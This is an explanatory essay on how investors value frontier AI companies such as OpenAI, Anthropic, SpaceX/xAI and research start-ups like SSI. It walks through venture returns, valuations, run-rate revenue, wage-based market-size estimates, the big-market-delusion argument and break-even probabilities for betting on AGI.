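# How Investors Think About Artificial General Intelligence and the Returns from Building It

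## How frontier AI companies raise money

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A handful of frontier AI companies train the most capable models, and several of them say they aim to build AGI. Google funds one of them, Google DeepMind, from its own profits. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have had to raise money from outside, and the sums have grown. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported as a record.

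Most of this money goes to computing power. A company has to buy or rent chips to train a model before it can sell access to it, and then needs more chips to run the model for customers. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so it had no shares to sell. When it set up a profit-making arm, OpenAI (2019) said it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff in the years ahead, and that it hoped to work out how to produce a return only after it had created safe AGI.

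### How venture capital earns its return

Venture capital is money invested in young private companies in the expectation that a few very large successes will pay for many failures. For example, a fund might put $5 million into each of twenty companies and wait ten years.

| Outcome | Companies | Money in | Money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails outright | 10 | $50m | $0 |
| Returns half | 6 | $30m | $15m |
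| Doubles | 3 | $15m | $30m |
| Returns fifty times | 1 | $5m | $250m |
| Whole fund | 20 | $100m | $295m |

The fund has almost tripled its money, earning about 11 per cent a year before fees. Its $95 million investment in the other nineteen companies returned only $45 million. If the last company, its best, had returned ten times the fund's investment instead of fifty, the fund would have received $95 million in total and made a loss.

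A venture investor has good reason to focus on how large a company could become if everything went right, and to care less about the most likely outcome, failure. A company that might build AGI suits this approach very well, because the payoff could be large enough to justify investing even if the chance of success is small. OpenAI's first investors agreed to cap their returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit. OpenAI called the multiple "commensurate with the risks in front of us". An investor who would receive either 100 times their money or nothing would break even on average if the chance of success were one in a hundred.

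That reasoning doesn't work for late investors. OpenAI sold shares in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and fifty times that is $42.6 trillion. Late investors have to settle for doubling or tripling their money, so they need much better odds. If an investment will either double or become worthless, it needs a 50% chance of doubling just to break even on average.

### How a company gets a price

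A valuation is the price of a whole company, calculated from what investors pay for part of it. OpenAI's *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024) reported that the company had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The new investors therefore bought about 4.2 per cent of the company, and nobody offered to buy all of it for $157 billion.

That figure was "post-money", meaning that it included the cash just raised. A "pre-money" valuation excludes that cash, and the difference changes how well earlier investors appear to have done. OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) gave a post-money valuation of $300 billion, and OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) gave a pre-money valuation of $730 billion for a round a year later. People who bought in 2025 therefore held shares worth about 2.4 times what they had paid, or somewhat less if OpenAI issued shares to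 staff in between. Using the later round's post-money valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026) would overstate their gain as 2.8 times, because $122 billion of that valuation was new money.

Run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, whatever it earned in the eleven months before. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* put Anthropic's run rate at $81 billion at the end of October 2026. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the nine months to the end of September. Both figures can be right because the company was growing so fast.

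How expensive a company looks depends on whether an investor compares its valuation with its run rate or its annual revenue. In *Anthropic*, an analysis for the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) divided the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion by its run rate of $47 billion and got a multiple of 20.5. The multiple rose to between 22 and 28 when Rolfes used the $35 billion to $44 billion that Anthropic was expected to book as revenue in 2026. Rolfes also warned that Anthropic counts everything customers pay cloud resellers, including the part the resellers keep, which makes its revenue look larger. The distinction between run rate and revenue is sound, but Anthropic has grown faster than Rolfes expected. It took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, and if the fourth quarter matches that, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, more than the run rate in May. Run rate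 makes a company look better than it should if growth is about to stop, but it can turn out too low if the company keeps growing.

Investors can value a company with a discounted cash flow, which adds up the cash they expect it to produce and counts later cash for less. To an investor who wants a yearly return of r, C dollars arriving in t years are worth C/(1 + r)^t today. At 12 per cent, $100 due in one year is worth $89 now, and $100 due in ten years is worth $32. Analysts can't forecast every year separately, so they usually assume that after some date the cash grows at a steady rate g for ever. All the cash after that date is then worth, at that date, the following year's cash divided by (r − g).

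Rolfes assumed a return of 12 per cent and a growth rate of 3 per cent, and calculated that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030 to justify its $965 billion price. If Anthropic produces $133 billion in 2030, it produces $137 billion the year after. Dividing that by 0.09, the difference between the two rates, gives a value of $1.52 trillion at the end of 2030, which is worth about $967 billion today when discounted over four years. All of the value in this calculation comes from the years after 2030. If the growth rate is 5 per cent instead of 3, the value today becomes $1.27 trillion. Small differences of opinion about those years, including opinions about AGI, can therefore move the price by hundreds of billions of dollars.

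A prospectus is the document a company files with the regulator before it sells shares to the public; in the United States the form is called an S-1. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and a public version on 26 October. Until the public filing, outsiders had to guess at much of its accounts. Rolfes wrote in June that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

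A company can report a large net loss in its prospectus while taking in more cash than it spends. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* highlighted a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz traced the loss to an accounting effect. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the amount it owed on them grew as the shares became more valuable. By Mowshowitz's reading, cash flow over the same six months was positive by $3.9 billion.

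### Who supplies the money

Venture funds invested first. OpenAI's backers in March 2019 included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman. As prices rose, growth funds, which are larger and buy into companies with substantial sales, began to provide much of the money, often joined by state investment funds. Anthropic named Coatue, T. Rowe Price and the Singaporean funds GIC and Temasek among the investors in its Series H round of May 2026 (companies letter their rounds in order). All of these investors want to sell their shares one day for more than they paid, so they need a stock market listing or another buyer. They therefore care about what the next investor will believe as well as what the company will eventually earn.

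Technology companies that sell chips or cloud computing can profit from an AI company both as investors and as suppliers. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. In February 2026, OpenAI received commitments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, and said it would use five gigawatts of computing capacity built on Nvidia's systems. Amazon owns nearly 15 per cent of Anthropic, and Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036.

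Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. If those chips cost $4 billion to make, the chipmaker earns $6 billion on the sale even if its shares in the AI company become worthless. It can therefore afford to pay more for the shares than a fund that has nothing to sell. If the AI company would have bought the same chips anyway, the investment brings the chipmaker no extra chip profit, and this reason for paying more disappears. Because suppliers may have this reason to pay more, a valuation from a round they led is weaker evidence of what the company is worth.

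Critics call the pattern circular financing. It can also run in the other direction, because Amazon and Google are both shareholders and customers of Anthropic. Rolfes thought related companies might account for 15 to 30 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. But circular financing cannot explain most of the growth. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from about 1,500 in 2025, and very few of those can be its investors.

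Buyers of public shares are the newest source of money. OpenAI, still a private company, raised over $3 billion from individuals through banks in March 2026, while Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market. Demand was so high that about half of the institutions that applied for Anthropic shares got none, and individuals received 15 per cent of the offering, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Buyers of public shares want the price to rise and want to be able to sell on any trading day. Some are funds that track a share index, which have to buy whatever enters the index. Pejic's *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026) partly credits Anthropic's entry into one such index for a rise from about $82 a share to more than $110 in the week to 1 December.

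Anthropic's public shareholders get little control in return for their money. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each ordinary public share has one vote, but the seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, enough to outvote all other shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company has the power to elect most of the directors. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) described public shareholders as having "zero voice", although their shares do carry votes.

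### Competing meanings of AGI

People who price these companies disagree about what AGI is. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A year later, when announcing Microsoft's investment, OpenAI described AGI in terms that sound more demanding, as a system able to master a field to the level of a world expert and to master more fields than any one person.

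Investors use both looser and narrower definitions of AGI. Sequoia Capital's *2026* defines it as "the ability to figure things out", and by that definition AGI has already arrived. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used a threshold of $100 billion in profit. OpenAI now relies less on the term. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasted the company's charter with the principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026, and found the newer text more concerned with the present and with who holds power.

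An investor's definition of AGI affects how they price a company, first because it changes when they expect AGI to arrive. Suppose AGI would bring its owner future profits worth $5 trillion on the day it arrives. At a 12 per cent discount rate, those profits are worth $3.2 trillion today if AGI is four years away, and $1.0 trillion if it is fourteen years away. Two investors can agree about the technology and the size of the profits and still differ threefold on price because they define AGI differently. An investor who thinks AGI is already here does not need to estimate an arrival date, and can look at how quickly customers are paying for it.

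The definitions also differ in what they imply about profit. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what a system can do, and a system could meet that definition while competition kept its owner's profits close to zero. If the definition is a profit threshold instead, a company could pass it by selling advertising, without building such a system.

Rights to a technology can depend on whether it counts as AGI. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would be OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI, so the sooner OpenAI's technology counted as AGI, the less Microsoft stood to gain from that arrangement.

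### Rounds and valuations, 2019 to 2026

The table below lists the amounts that companies announced or the press reported, which can exceed the cash the companies have received. OpenAI described its $122 billion as "committed capital", and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's part depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Anthropic (2026) announced a Series H of $65 billion, including $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier.

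OpenAI's November 2026 funding round is known only from press reports. The company had sought $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, citing CNBC, reported that it was raising $15 billion at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI still needs the money. Pejic put its third-quarter operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's loss of $567 million. OpenAI has also postponed its own stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise*. Pejic expects a listing to value the company well below $1.25 trillion.

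The figures for Anthropic's Series F and Series G come from CMC Markets, a broker. The $1.5 trillion figure for its listing comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It is the company's value at the offer price, including employees' options and restricted shares. The Irish Times' figure is lower, at $1.3 trillion, even though it is based on the first day's higher closing price, apparently because it excludes those options and shares.

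The table omits Anthropic's rounds before September 2025 and Microsoft's investments in OpenAI after 2019. Those investments brought Microsoft's total in OpenAI to $13 billion by October 2024, according to Nairametrics. A dash means that the figure is not in the source listed in the last column.

| Date | Company | Amount raised | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | OpenAI, first outside investors | – | – | OpenAI |
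| July 2019 | OpenAI, from Microsoft | $1bn | – | OpenAI |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6bn | $157bn | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40bn | $300bn | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Series F | $13bn | – | CMC Markets |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Series G | $30bn | $380bn | CMC Markets |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn | $852bn | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, Series H | $65bn | $965bn | Anthropic |
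| November 2026 | OpenAI | $15bn | $1.25tn | Asianet Newsable (press report) |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, public listing | $81.3bn, plus $26bn placed privately | $1.5tn | Hindustan Times; Mint for the private placement |

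## Measuring the market by the world's wages

A price of more than a trillion dollars makes sense only if a company can sell into a very large market. Companies usually measure that market as a total addressable market (TAM), the revenue they would have if they captured every sale in the market they claim to serve. For a company that sells business software, the natural limit is what businesses spend on software. Many AI investors set a much higher limit by counting wages as the market, because AGI would do work that employers now pay people to do.

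World GDP is nearly $111 trillion a year, according to Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026). If a little under half of that goes to wages, the world's wage bill is about $50 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM* collects forecasts that the business software market will be $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in 2030. Counting wages instead of software budgets therefore makes the market roughly forty times larger.

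### How SpaceX reached $28.5 trillion

The largest figure so far is $28.5 trillion, from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which took over his AI company xAI in February 2026 and filed to sell shares to the public in May. Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, reported that the company called this "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history". The figure is about a quarter of the planet's GDP and about 1,500 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June, kept the figure but dropped the word "actionable". Levine (2026), in *SpaceX Investors Can't Complain*, pointed out that every earlier company sold things to people on Earth, so the most it could claim as its market was the planet's GDP.

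The table lists the parts of the total. SpaceX explained the first three calculations in its filing, and Cape Fear reconstructed the other four.

| Part | Claimed market | Likely calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Space | $370bn | A research firm's estimate of the market in 2025 |
| Satellite broadband | $870bn | 1.8bn households at $31 a month, plus about $205bn from businesses and governments |
| Satellite mobile | $740bn | 8bn devices at about $8 a month |
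| AI infrastructure | $2.4tn | Forecast data-centre capacity at today's chip rental prices |
| AI subscriptions for consumers | $760bn | 5.5bn people at about $11.75 a month |
| Digital advertising | $600bn | World spending on digital advertising |
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7tn | The size of the world's digital economy |

The broadband estimate shows how generous the method is. SpaceX had 10.3 million Starlink subscribers in March 2026, but the estimate counts every household the company could conceivably connect, even city households that already have fibre.

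For AI infrastructure, Cape Fear Advisors started from a forecast by the research organisation RAND that data centres will need 235 gigawatts of power in 2030. If AI uses 70 per cent of that and each chip needs 1.3 kilowatts, the power would supply about 126 million chips. Renting them out 80 per cent of the time at $3.33 an hour would bring in $2.95 trillion a year. That is well above SpaceX's estimate of $2.4 trillion, so at least one of SpaceX's inputs must have been lower. The result depends heavily on the rental price, which was about $8 an hour in early 2023. Cape Fear expects a price of about $1.75 in 2030, which would cut SpaceX's estimate roughly in half.

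AI applications for businesses make up $22.7 trillion of the total, or four-fifths. Cape Fear traced that figure to a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that Saudi Arabia and five other countries founded in 2020. The organisation measures all economic activity that relies on digital technology or benefits significantly from it, including goods sold online, card payments and the telephone industry. SpaceX lists the report among its sources and the two numbers match, so Cape Fear is probably right. SpaceX also wrote of serving the "digital needs" of the world's largest industries in the draft filing that The Star (2026) described in April, which supports the same conclusion.

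A matching total isn't proof, however, because Cape Fear also came close to SpaceX's broadband total while using a price of $42 a month instead of SpaceX's $31. SpaceX also said it had left out China and Russia, while the organisation's figure covers the whole world.

If Cape Fear is right, the largest figure in SpaceX's prospectus measures the digital economy, not wages. SpaceX's total would then count some markets twice, because telecommunications, online advertising and data centres are part of the digital economy but are also listed separately. The wage argument appears elsewhere in the filing, where SpaceX wrote that the value of AGI comes from making "limitless duplicates of human-like intelligence". The company told investors not to give its market estimates undue weight.

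### Selling the work instead of the software

In the essay *Services*, Julien Bek, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, makes a more careful version of the wage argument. His example is a company that spends $10,000 a year on accounting software and $120,000 on an accountant to close the books. A firm that sells better accounting software can compete for the $10,000, while one that delivers closed books, with AI doing most of the work, can also compete for the $120,000. Bek calls the first kind of product a copilot and the second an autopilot. He estimates that customers spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software.

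Bek advises founders to begin with work that companies already outsource. The customer has a budget for this work, is used to outsiders doing it and pays for a result, so it can switch to an AI supplier by changing contractors, without the reorganisation that replacing employees would require. Bek still counts all labour spending in a trade as the eventual market, including what customers pay their own staff.

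The essay lists ten trades, from routine legal work at $20 billion to $25 billion up to management consulting at $300 billion to $400 billion. They total between $1.1 trillion and $1.4 trillion, although some of the figures cover only the United States and several are minimums. That is about 5 or 6 per cent of what SpaceX claimed for AI applications in business. *A system of agents brings 'services as software' to life*, from another venture firm, Foundation Capital, gave a figure between the two, $4.6 trillion. Notion Capital agreed with Bek in *Betting on Service-as-Software. What I've learned from my recent investments* and described its own investments in several companies of this kind. All three firms back such companies and gain if other investors accept the argument.

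These are estimates of what customers pay for human work. An AI company that takes over the work will receive only part of that money.

### From wages to one company's revenue

Four numbers connect the wage bill to the revenue of a single AI vendor:

vendor's revenue = wage bill × share of work automated × AI price as a fraction of the wage × vendor's market share

In round numbers, if AI takes over work that accounts for 20 per cent of a $50 trillion global wage bill, it replaces $10 trillion in wages. If AI vendors charge a tenth as much for that work, they receive $1 trillion in total, and a vendor with 30 per cent of the market receives $300 billion. That is nearly four times Anthropic's run rate at the end of October 2026, but only 0.6 per cent of the wage bill. The other $9 trillion of the replaced wages goes to employers and their customers.

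An investor who treats the whole wage bill as one company's market has in effect set the last three numbers to 100 per cent. For that to be right, AI would have to do all the work at the price people charged, and one company would have to make every sale.

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result, so the one that matters most is the one investors know least about. There is some evidence on price. Sierra, which sells AI for customer service, charges $5 for each support request it resolves, or 25 per cent of the $20 cost for a person, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026), though the example comes from one of Sierra's investors. Beliƫnas (2026) put the figure much lower, with companies spending three cents on AI for every dollar they stop spending on people. The first figure is the price of a finished task and the second compares whole budgets, so they aren't strictly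 comparable, but they make a reasonable range.

The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Vendor's revenue, low to high | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage bill | $45tn | $50tn | $55tn | $270bn to $330bn | 1.2 |
| Share of work automated | 10% | 20% | 40% | $150bn to $600bn | 4 |
| AI price as a fraction of the wage | 3% | 10% | 25% | $90bn to $750bn | 8.3 |
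| Vendor's market share | 10% | 30% | 50% | $100bn to $500bn | 5 |

With these ranges, the vendor's earnings depend most on price and hardly at all on the size of the wage bill. But the ranges for automation and market share are guesses, and if the share of work automated could be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent, it would matter slightly more than price. The vendor earns $13.5 billion with all four numbers at their low values and $2.75 trillion with all four at their high values, about 200 times as much.

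The numbers also affect one another, because customers automate more when AI is cheaper. But more automation doesn't always bring vendors more money. If the price falls from 10 to 5 per cent of the wage, the share of work automated has to double from 20 to 40 per cent to keep revenue the same.

### Who keeps the savings

Suppose a support request costs $20 when a person handles it and $1 in computing when an AI does. A company with the only AI good enough for the job could charge almost $20. If three companies have equally good AI, each can win customers by undercutting the other two, and the price falls towards $1. The AI does the same work in both cases, but vendors could earn almost twenty times as much revenue in the first.

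Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, push prices down further. A customer who can use one pays only for computing, so a company selling a model of similar quality can't charge much more than that. In an interview published as Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, suggested that about 85 per cent of AI uses don't need the most expensive chips and huge amounts of data. He thought OpenAI's recent price cuts might mean it was going after that cheaper market. The 85 per cent is his impression rather than a measurement. Frontier AI companies can charge more for harder work, which still needs the best models.

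Damodaran saw a different problem with replacing highly paid workers. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, but AI uses data centres and electricity every time it runs. If an AI good enough to replace a consultant costs $600,000 a year, it is worth buying only to replace consultants who earn more than that. The vendor has to charge more than its running costs but less than the wage, and Damodaran doubted that those costs would fall easily. Anthropic's small operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 is a reason to be less pessimistic, because its revenue already covered nearly all of its operating costs.

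The vendor may also have to share its revenue with other AI companies. Bek, writing for founders who build products on models such as Claude, argued that a company selling finished work gains every time the model improves. If that company charges $5 for a support request, it pays part of the money to its suppliers, including the company that trained the model. A frontier AI company that wants the whole $5 has to sell the finished work itself, in competition with its own customers.

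AI also can't do some of the work. Sequoia Capital separates "intelligence", meaning work that follows rules, however complicated, from "judgement", which takes experience and taste. In a service that costs $100, $80 might pay for intelligence and $20 for judgement. If AI does the intelligence part for $8, the service costs $28, and only 29 per cent of that pays for AI, even though AI does most of the work. Free AI would save the customer only another $8, and the firm still couldn't serve more customers than its remaining people have time for.

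Some jobs involve little that software can do. Damodaran gave plumbing as an example and suggested that the upper limit for the AI market should include only white-collar pay. On that view, $50 trillion is too high a starting point unless robots improve as well.

### Whether cheap intelligence creates new demand

Supporters of the wage argument can reply that today's wages set too low a limit on the market, because cheap AI will do work that nobody pays for now. Bek gives the example of purchasing, where most large companies negotiate seriously with only their top 20 per cent of suppliers because the savings from the others wouldn't cover the staff time. Bek estimates that poorly managed contracts cost companies 2 to 5 per cent of what they spend on purchases. A company that buys $1 billion a year would lose $20 million to $50 million of it, and AI could recover some of that without replacing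 anyone.

Companies have underestimated their markets before. Axios noted that Amazon's 1997 prospectus described a worldwide book market of $90 billion. Amazon went on to sell far more than books.

If the price of a task drops by 90 per cent, customers must buy more than ten times as much before vendors earn more. The extra work is also usually worth less to the customer than the old. If checking the small suppliers' contracts had been worth a person's wage, the company would already have hired someone to do it. The amount of work AI does could therefore grow much faster than the revenue from it.

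Damodaran also worried about demand. The largest market estimates assume that AI replaces many people, perhaps half of all white-collar workers, and those people are also customers. The money employers save would go to shareholders, remaining staff, or customers through lower prices. But these groups may not buy what the displaced workers bought, which could hurt companies that sell to those workers.

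### The big market delusion

Investors can overpay for companies even if the market turns out as large as they expect. *The Big Market Delusion* (Cornell and Damodaran, 2020) argues that big markets attract overconfident founders and investors, who together push up the price of every company in the market until a correction comes. Its examples are e-commerce, online advertising and cannabis. Overconfidence is hard to avoid because people who doubt they can win a market rarely start a company in it.

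Suppose AI vendors will earn $1 trillion in total revenue, as in the central case above, and investors price five companies on the assumption that each will have 30 per cent of the market. Any one of those forecasts could be right, but together they require $1.5 trillion of revenue, $500 billion more than customers will spend. Some of the five must therefore disappoint their shareholders, even if AI does everything investors hoped.

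Damodaran (2019) found that Uber, Slack and WeWork had all pointed to the size of their markets when asked to justify their prices. Uber's prospectus claimed a market of $5.7 trillion. Axios cited a Reuters columnist who said this covered roughly every journey in 175 countries, including public transport. In his summary of Damodaran's argument, the investor Roger Montgomery adds that companies' markets often overlap. When a business pays for an AI application, part of the money goes to the company that trained the model, and part of that goes to a data centre. The application's seller, the model company and the data centre can all count the same dollar as part of their own markets.

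Damodaran applied the idea to AI in the June 2026 interview, a week after SpaceX's shares began trading. He accepted an AI market of $5 trillion or $6 trillion but not $26 trillion, and thought even $10 trillion would require AI to replace people instead of helping them. SpaceX had listed at $1.8 trillion and was trading at about $2.7 trillion, while he valued it at $1.3 trillion. Margins concerned him as much as market size. A $10 trillion market with a gross margin of 40 per cent produces $4 trillion in gross profit, but a $3 trillion market with a margin of 20 per cent produces only $600 billion. He expected AI companies as a group to fall in price, though a few would be large winners, and he would not buy the whole group.

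Investors lose money on the businesses that fail in such episodes, but Fortune (2024) quoted both authors' view that bubbles are "not necessarily a negative", because the technology and the businesses that survive can change the economy permanently.

The best counterargument is that high prices for several rivals can be consistent with one another. Suppose one of five companies will win the entire $1 trillion market and nobody knows which. If each has a one-in-five chance, investors should price each as if it will earn $200 billion, and the five forecasts add up to $1 trillion. Four of the companies will fail, but an investor who bought all five at those prices won't have overpaid. A critic therefore has to show that the expected shares add up to more than the whole market, not just that most of the companies will lose.

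Five companies with $300 billion of revenue each would together take $1.5 trillion, or 25 to 30 per cent of the $5 trillion to $6 trillion market that Damodaran accepts. A market that size has room for all of them, so the case against their valuations would depend on margins. A $1 trillion market would be too small. For the market to reach $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion with a fifth of the world's work automated, AI companies would have to charge half of what people earn for that work. If they charged a tenth, AI would have to do all the work in the world, or customers would have to spend another $4 trillion a year on things they don't pay anyone to do today.

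## Investing in AI companies that have no revenue

Investors can compare what Anthropic claims about its market with what it sells. Other AI companies have raised billions of dollars with nothing to sell, because their founders want to build AGI or make some other breakthrough before working out how to earn money. OpenAI raised money this way in 2019.

### What OpenAI told its first investors

In the spring of 2019, according to Merchant's report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, an interviewer asked Sam Altman how OpenAI would make money. Altman replied that OpenAI had never had any revenue and had no plans for any. He had given investors a "soft promise" that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system "to figure out a way to generate an investment return for you". The audience laughed, but Altman said he expected this to happen. By July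 OpenAI was also considering licensing some of its early technology to pay for the research, its co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune.

OpenAI's 100-times cap on investors' returns applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor and expected later investors to get lower multiples. The non-profit's board controlled the business, and only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors then received nothing.

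Vinod Khosla's venture firm accepted these terms and invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. In *OpenAI's original VC bet*, Lazarus (2026) reports that this was twice Khosla's largest previous initial investment, and that he wrote to his fund's backers admitting that the deal looked "foolhardy". The cap limited the firm's return to $5 billion. A 5 per cent stake would be worth that much once OpenAI was worth $100 billion, or $200 billion if new share issues had halved the stake. OpenAI's valuation had passed both figures by March 2025. Two months later, OpenAI (2025) announced the restructuring that removed the cap.

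OpenAI also warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". That wording may date from after 2019. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) quotes it from OpenAI's website as of December 2023, in a description of the operating agreement of a subsidiary that Microsoft partly owned. The paper also quotes the notice on the paperwork for the 2019 partnership, in which OpenAI warned that the partnership might never make a profit but did not mention donations. The 2023 *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* of Aestas, LLC, an OpenAI affiliate, opens with nearly the same notice.

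### Research start-ups since 2024

Investors now call companies that put research before products "neolabs". Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cited The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a clear example. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 to build a single product, a safe AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. Investors valued it at $5 billion that September. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* put its 2025 valuation at $30 billion, when it had about 20 employees, and Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* put it at $32 billion. Sutskever committed to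 little in return, saying in November 2025 that he had some promising ideas and wanted to investigate them.

Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026, but only after getting "rare access" to the company's secret research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Nvidia will also supply SSI's computing platform, so it has reasons to invest as a supplier as well as an investor. In August, the fund manager Gavin Baker said SSI planned to release its first model that month, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026).

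Thinking Machines Lab, run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, already charges customers for adapting AI models to their own data. Its annual revenue is more than $100 million, according to Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones*. In November 2026 it was close to raising $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion before the new money, according to iXBT's *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). That valuation is up to 400 times its annual revenue, whereas investors valued Anthropic at about 20 times its annualized revenue in May.

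The table lists these two companies and some other large research start-ups. The figures for Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, come from Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. Those for AMI Labs and the later Flapping Airplanes round come from Ámbito's *Neolabs*, and those for Reflection AI and Humans& come from Mint. SSI's total is uncertain because The Economist put it at $8 billion and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put it at $7 billion. A dash means that these reports do not give the detail.

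| Company | Amount raised | Valuation | Plan | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | $5bn in November 2026 | $50bn (reported) | Design new drugs with AI | No drug tested in people |
| Thinking Machines | $2bn, with $5bn more close to agreed | $40bn (proposed) | Models and tools that customers can adapt | Over $100m a year in revenue |
| SSI | $7bn to $8bn in total | $32bn | Build safe superintelligence | No product in July; first model planned for August |
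| Reflection AI | $2bn in October 2025 | $8bn | Build an open-weight model | – |
| Humans& | $480m in January 2026 | $4.48bn | AI that helps people work together | – |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180m in January 2026, then $1bn | $1.5bn in January | Train models with less data and computing | No product on sale |
| AMI Labs | About $1bn in March 2026 | – | AI that understands the physical world | Researching new kinds of model |

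### Working out the break-even chance

Investors can't value a company like SSI using the usual multiples of revenue or profit. They have to treat it as a bet with a small chance of a vast payoff, and ask how large that chance must be to justify the price.

Suppose a fund pays $32 million for 0.1 per cent of a company valued at $32 billion. It wants an average return of 20 per cent a year and expects to know the result in eight years, so its stake must grow to $138 million on average ($32 million × 1.2⁸). Suppose also that the company will be worth $5 trillion if it succeeds, but that by then it will have sold enough new shares to pay for computing power that the fund's stake has halved to 0.05 per cent. That stake would be worth $2.5 billion if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. The fund earns its target return on average if the chance of success is $138 million divided by $2.5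 billion, or 5.5 per cent.

In general, for a price P, a required return r, a wait of T years, a fraction d of the stake lost to dilution and a successful outcome worth V:

break-even chance = P × (1 + r)^T / ((1 − d) × V)

The 20 per cent is the return the fund wants after allowing for failure. Venture investors sometimes ask for 50 per cent or more on a forecast that assumes success, because the higher rate makes up for the companies that fail. Using such a rate here would count the risk of failure twice.

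The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Central value | More favourable | Break-even chance | Less favourable | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $32bn | $16bn | 2.8% | $64bn | 11.0% |
| Value if successful | $5tn | $10tn | 2.8% | $1tn | 27.5% |
| Years to wait | 8 | 4 | 2.7% | 12 | 11.4% |
| Stake lost to dilution | 50% | 25% | 3.7% | 75% | 11.0% |
| Required return | 20% | 10% | 2.7% | 30% | 10.4% |

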